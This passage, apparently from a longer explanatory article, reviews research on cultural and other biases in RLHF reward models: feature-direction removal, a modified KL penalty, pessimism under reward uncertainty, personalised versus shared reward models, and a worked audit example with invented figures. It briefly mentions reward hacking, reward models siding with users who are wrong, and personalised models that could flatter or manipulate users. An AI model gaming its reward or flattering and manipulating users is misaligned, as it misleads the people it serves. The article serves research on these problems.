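The correction grows with how strongly the text shows the feature (p · h) and how much the score depends on it (w · p). Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely.

Fein's team tested this on five reward models. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The method also reduced the models' bias against answers that admit uncertainty, and reduced position bias in three of the five. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, but that margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are about 5 points apart.

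The strength of the removal has to be tuned for each model. In a test of whether reward models prefer confident wording only when an answer is correct, full removal raised one Skywork model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. The method failed for flattery because it could not stop the models from siding with users who were wrong without also making them side less often with users who were right. Sensitivity to particular language models' styles appears similarly hard to remove.

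Fein and colleagues did not test the method on cultural values. Even if it worked there, it could only remove a reward model's cultural preference. In the earlier two-feature example, it would set the weight on local fit to zero, so a clear local answer would score the same as a clear American one even if local readers strongly preferred the local one.

### Changing the penalty

To remove the bias that the KL penalty causes, Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the reference model from the penalty and maximising the average of

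r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The second term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. For two answers, the optimum is where

final odds = exp(r(A) − r(B))

The starting odds no longer appear. If 70% of people prefer B, B's lead is 0.85 and the policy gives B 70% of the time, regardless of how often it gave B before.

In practice, this version rewarded gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to score them low. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with the restricted term.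 When they multiplied the reward by ten, the best result was a fall from 1.53 to 1.33.

The first of these gains came with drawbacks. Answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 (lower values usually mean more natural text). Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to encourage variety.

The method also helps least with the answers most likely to be missing. If the reference model almost never gives traditional advice, that advice falls below the threshold and still carries the old penalty. Because the policy now matches the reward model more closely, it also reproduces any biases the reward model inherited from its base model.

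### When no score is reliable

One response to an unreliable score is to trust it less. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general principle, pessimism, which gives an answer a lower effective reward when the reward model is unsure about it. A simple version is

effective reward = score − k × uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates uncertainty by predicting a range of scores for each answer and adjusting its width on held-out data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers whose features are unusual for the fine-tuned model that the policy started from.

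Both methods are meant to prevent reward hacking rather than fix poor coverage, and they can make the effects of poor coverage worse. Suppose a familiar kind of answer scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and an answer in a style missing from the data scores 1.3 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With k at 1, the effective rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, so the policy learns to prefer the familiar answer. Pessimism therefore makes a policy cautious towards the groups that the data left out. The uncertainty is better used to decide which comparisons to send to people. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating it but deliberately leaves out policy training, so it doesn't show which estimates help a policy.

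Written criteria are a better choice when people can state what the data leave out. For example, a Malaysian adviser could write that advice about a manager should avoid embarrassing the manager in front of others. The norm check in *CRISP* works this way and raised the CultureForest scores of two of the three policies. But someone has to know the norm, and the judge still relies on what it learned in pretraining for anything the criteria don't cover. Criteria may also be too narrow for open-ended work, as reference answers sometimes were for legal writing.

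If the policy almost never gives the answer people want, no reward can reinforce it. The developer can then add examples of the answer to the supervised fine-tuning data, which shifted models' stances considerably in experiments by Bhatia's team. Removing unwanted examples is less dependable, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini. Changing the pretraining data would address inherited bias at its source, but it requires retraining the base model, so most developers would do better to compare other base models first.

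### One score for everyone, or several

None of these remedies settles whose preferences the score should follow. The best argument for a single reward model is that it applies the same standards to everyone, and outsiders can audit them. A single model also learns from all the data, while a small group may have too few comparisons to train its own. And it cannot reward telling one user that a vaccine is safe and another that it is not because each prefers to hear it.

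*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a score averaged across users reflects the preferences of no real user. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and directness gets an answer that is wrong for them on all three. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on one benchmark, and a system that serves thousands of small personal add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. Even *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which presents a leading single reward model, concedes that the model may favour certain kinds of response and that the fixed guidelines used for annotation may miss minority preferences.

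Group models need less data than personal ones, and an outsider can inspect a few dozen of them. How much they help depends on how well group membership predicts the preference. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other want frank advice. A single score would satisfy 50% of people overall, and a separate score for each country would satisfy 60%. Personal models would satisfy 80% if they guessed that share of users' preferences correctly. In the five-country survey behind Community Alignment, most of the variation in values was within countries, which is a strong argument against grouping people by nationality.

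More tailored models are more likely to entrench harmful views. A country's reward model could learn a prejudice that most of its annotators share and apply it to the people it targets. SCPO reduces the weight of extreme preferences for this reason, but it measures disagreement rather than harm, so it would equally discount a minority that rejects a prejudice in the global model. Personal models could flatter users, manipulate them, or keep them from changing their minds. Gârbacea accepts these risks and proposes limits under which tone, length and technical level may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards and user control, and facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. The proposal is least specific about value-laden topics, which include the hardest cases, such as religious or family advice. A single model can also spread the majority's prejudices to everyone.

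The disagreement is partly about what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possible roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, it doesn't matter whether they represent the population. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, leaving out a group can make the evidence worse. If they have authority to decide how the model behaves, leaving out a group is unfair in itself, and a small minority may deserve more influence than its numbers give it.

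A sensible default is to use a shared score for accuracy and safety, and to add a separate score only where an audit finds a large, stable disagreement and users can choose which version applies to them. Developers can keep the option of separate scores open by storing each annotator's labels individually. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that such labels can be used to train reward models that represent several views, which averages do not allow.

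### From an audit result to a remedy

Suppose a developer is preparing an assistant for users in Malaysia and audits its advice about difficult managers. (All the numbers here are invented.) The audit finds that:

- only 40 of 1,000 workplace prompts in the preference data offered both frank and indirect advice
- the reward model scores frank advice 0.6 points higher when the answers are equally good, while one trained on the same data from another base model scores indirect advice 0.1 higher
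- local annotators who see both kinds choose indirect advice 65% of the time
- the policy gives indirect advice in 8% of its replies

The two reward models disagree, which suggests that the preference data did not determine the score, and the first finding explains why. The data lack the relevant comparisons, so the remedy is to collect them. Removing a "frankness" direction would at best make the reward model score frank and less frank responses equally. Pessimism, which lowers the reward where it is uncertain, would favour what the policy already does.

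Before collecting comparisons, the developer should decide which preferences it will not follow. It might rule that advice to keep quiet about harassment never earns a higher score, however many annotators prefer it. It then generates pairs of frank and indirect answers and buys comparisons from local annotators in batches of 500. Roughly 100,000 general comparisons narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but far fewer should be enough if every pair contains the relevant contrast.

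For the stopping test, the developer sets aside 400 comparisons, each from a different person who supplied no training data. The margin of error around 65% is then about 5 points. Collection stops when two conditions hold:

1. The reward model's average predicted share for indirect advice is within 5 points of the annotators' share after two batches in a row.
2. A test on 2,000 general comparisons rules out a loss of more than 2 points of accuracy.

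| Local comparisons added | Predicted share for indirect advice | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | – |
| 500 | 49% | −0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 58% | −0.3 points |
| 1,500 | 63% | −0.4 points |
| 2,000 | 65% | −0.5 points |

The first condition holds after 2,000 comparisons. For the second, suppose that exactly one of the old and new reward models is correct on 120 of the 2,000 general pairs. The standard error of the change is about √120 / 2,000, or 0.55 points, so the loss is unlikely to exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.55 ≈ 1.4 points. Both conditions therefore hold, and the developer can stop. If the predicted share had stalled at 49%, the next step would have been to try another base model or a judge with written criteria. If general accuracy had fallen too far, a separate reward model for these users would have been safer.

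The policy needs its own test. Indirect advice now leads by about 0.62 points. With β at 0.1, the odds formula gives

(8 / 92) × exp(0.62 / 0.1) ≈ 43 to 1

The policy would give indirect advice 98% of the time, although 35% of local annotators prefer frankness. Setting β to 0.2 would lower that share to about 66%, but it would also limit how much training changes the policy's responses to every other prompt. For this kind of question, the developer could instead train the assistant to ask whether the user feels able to raise the matter directly with the manager.
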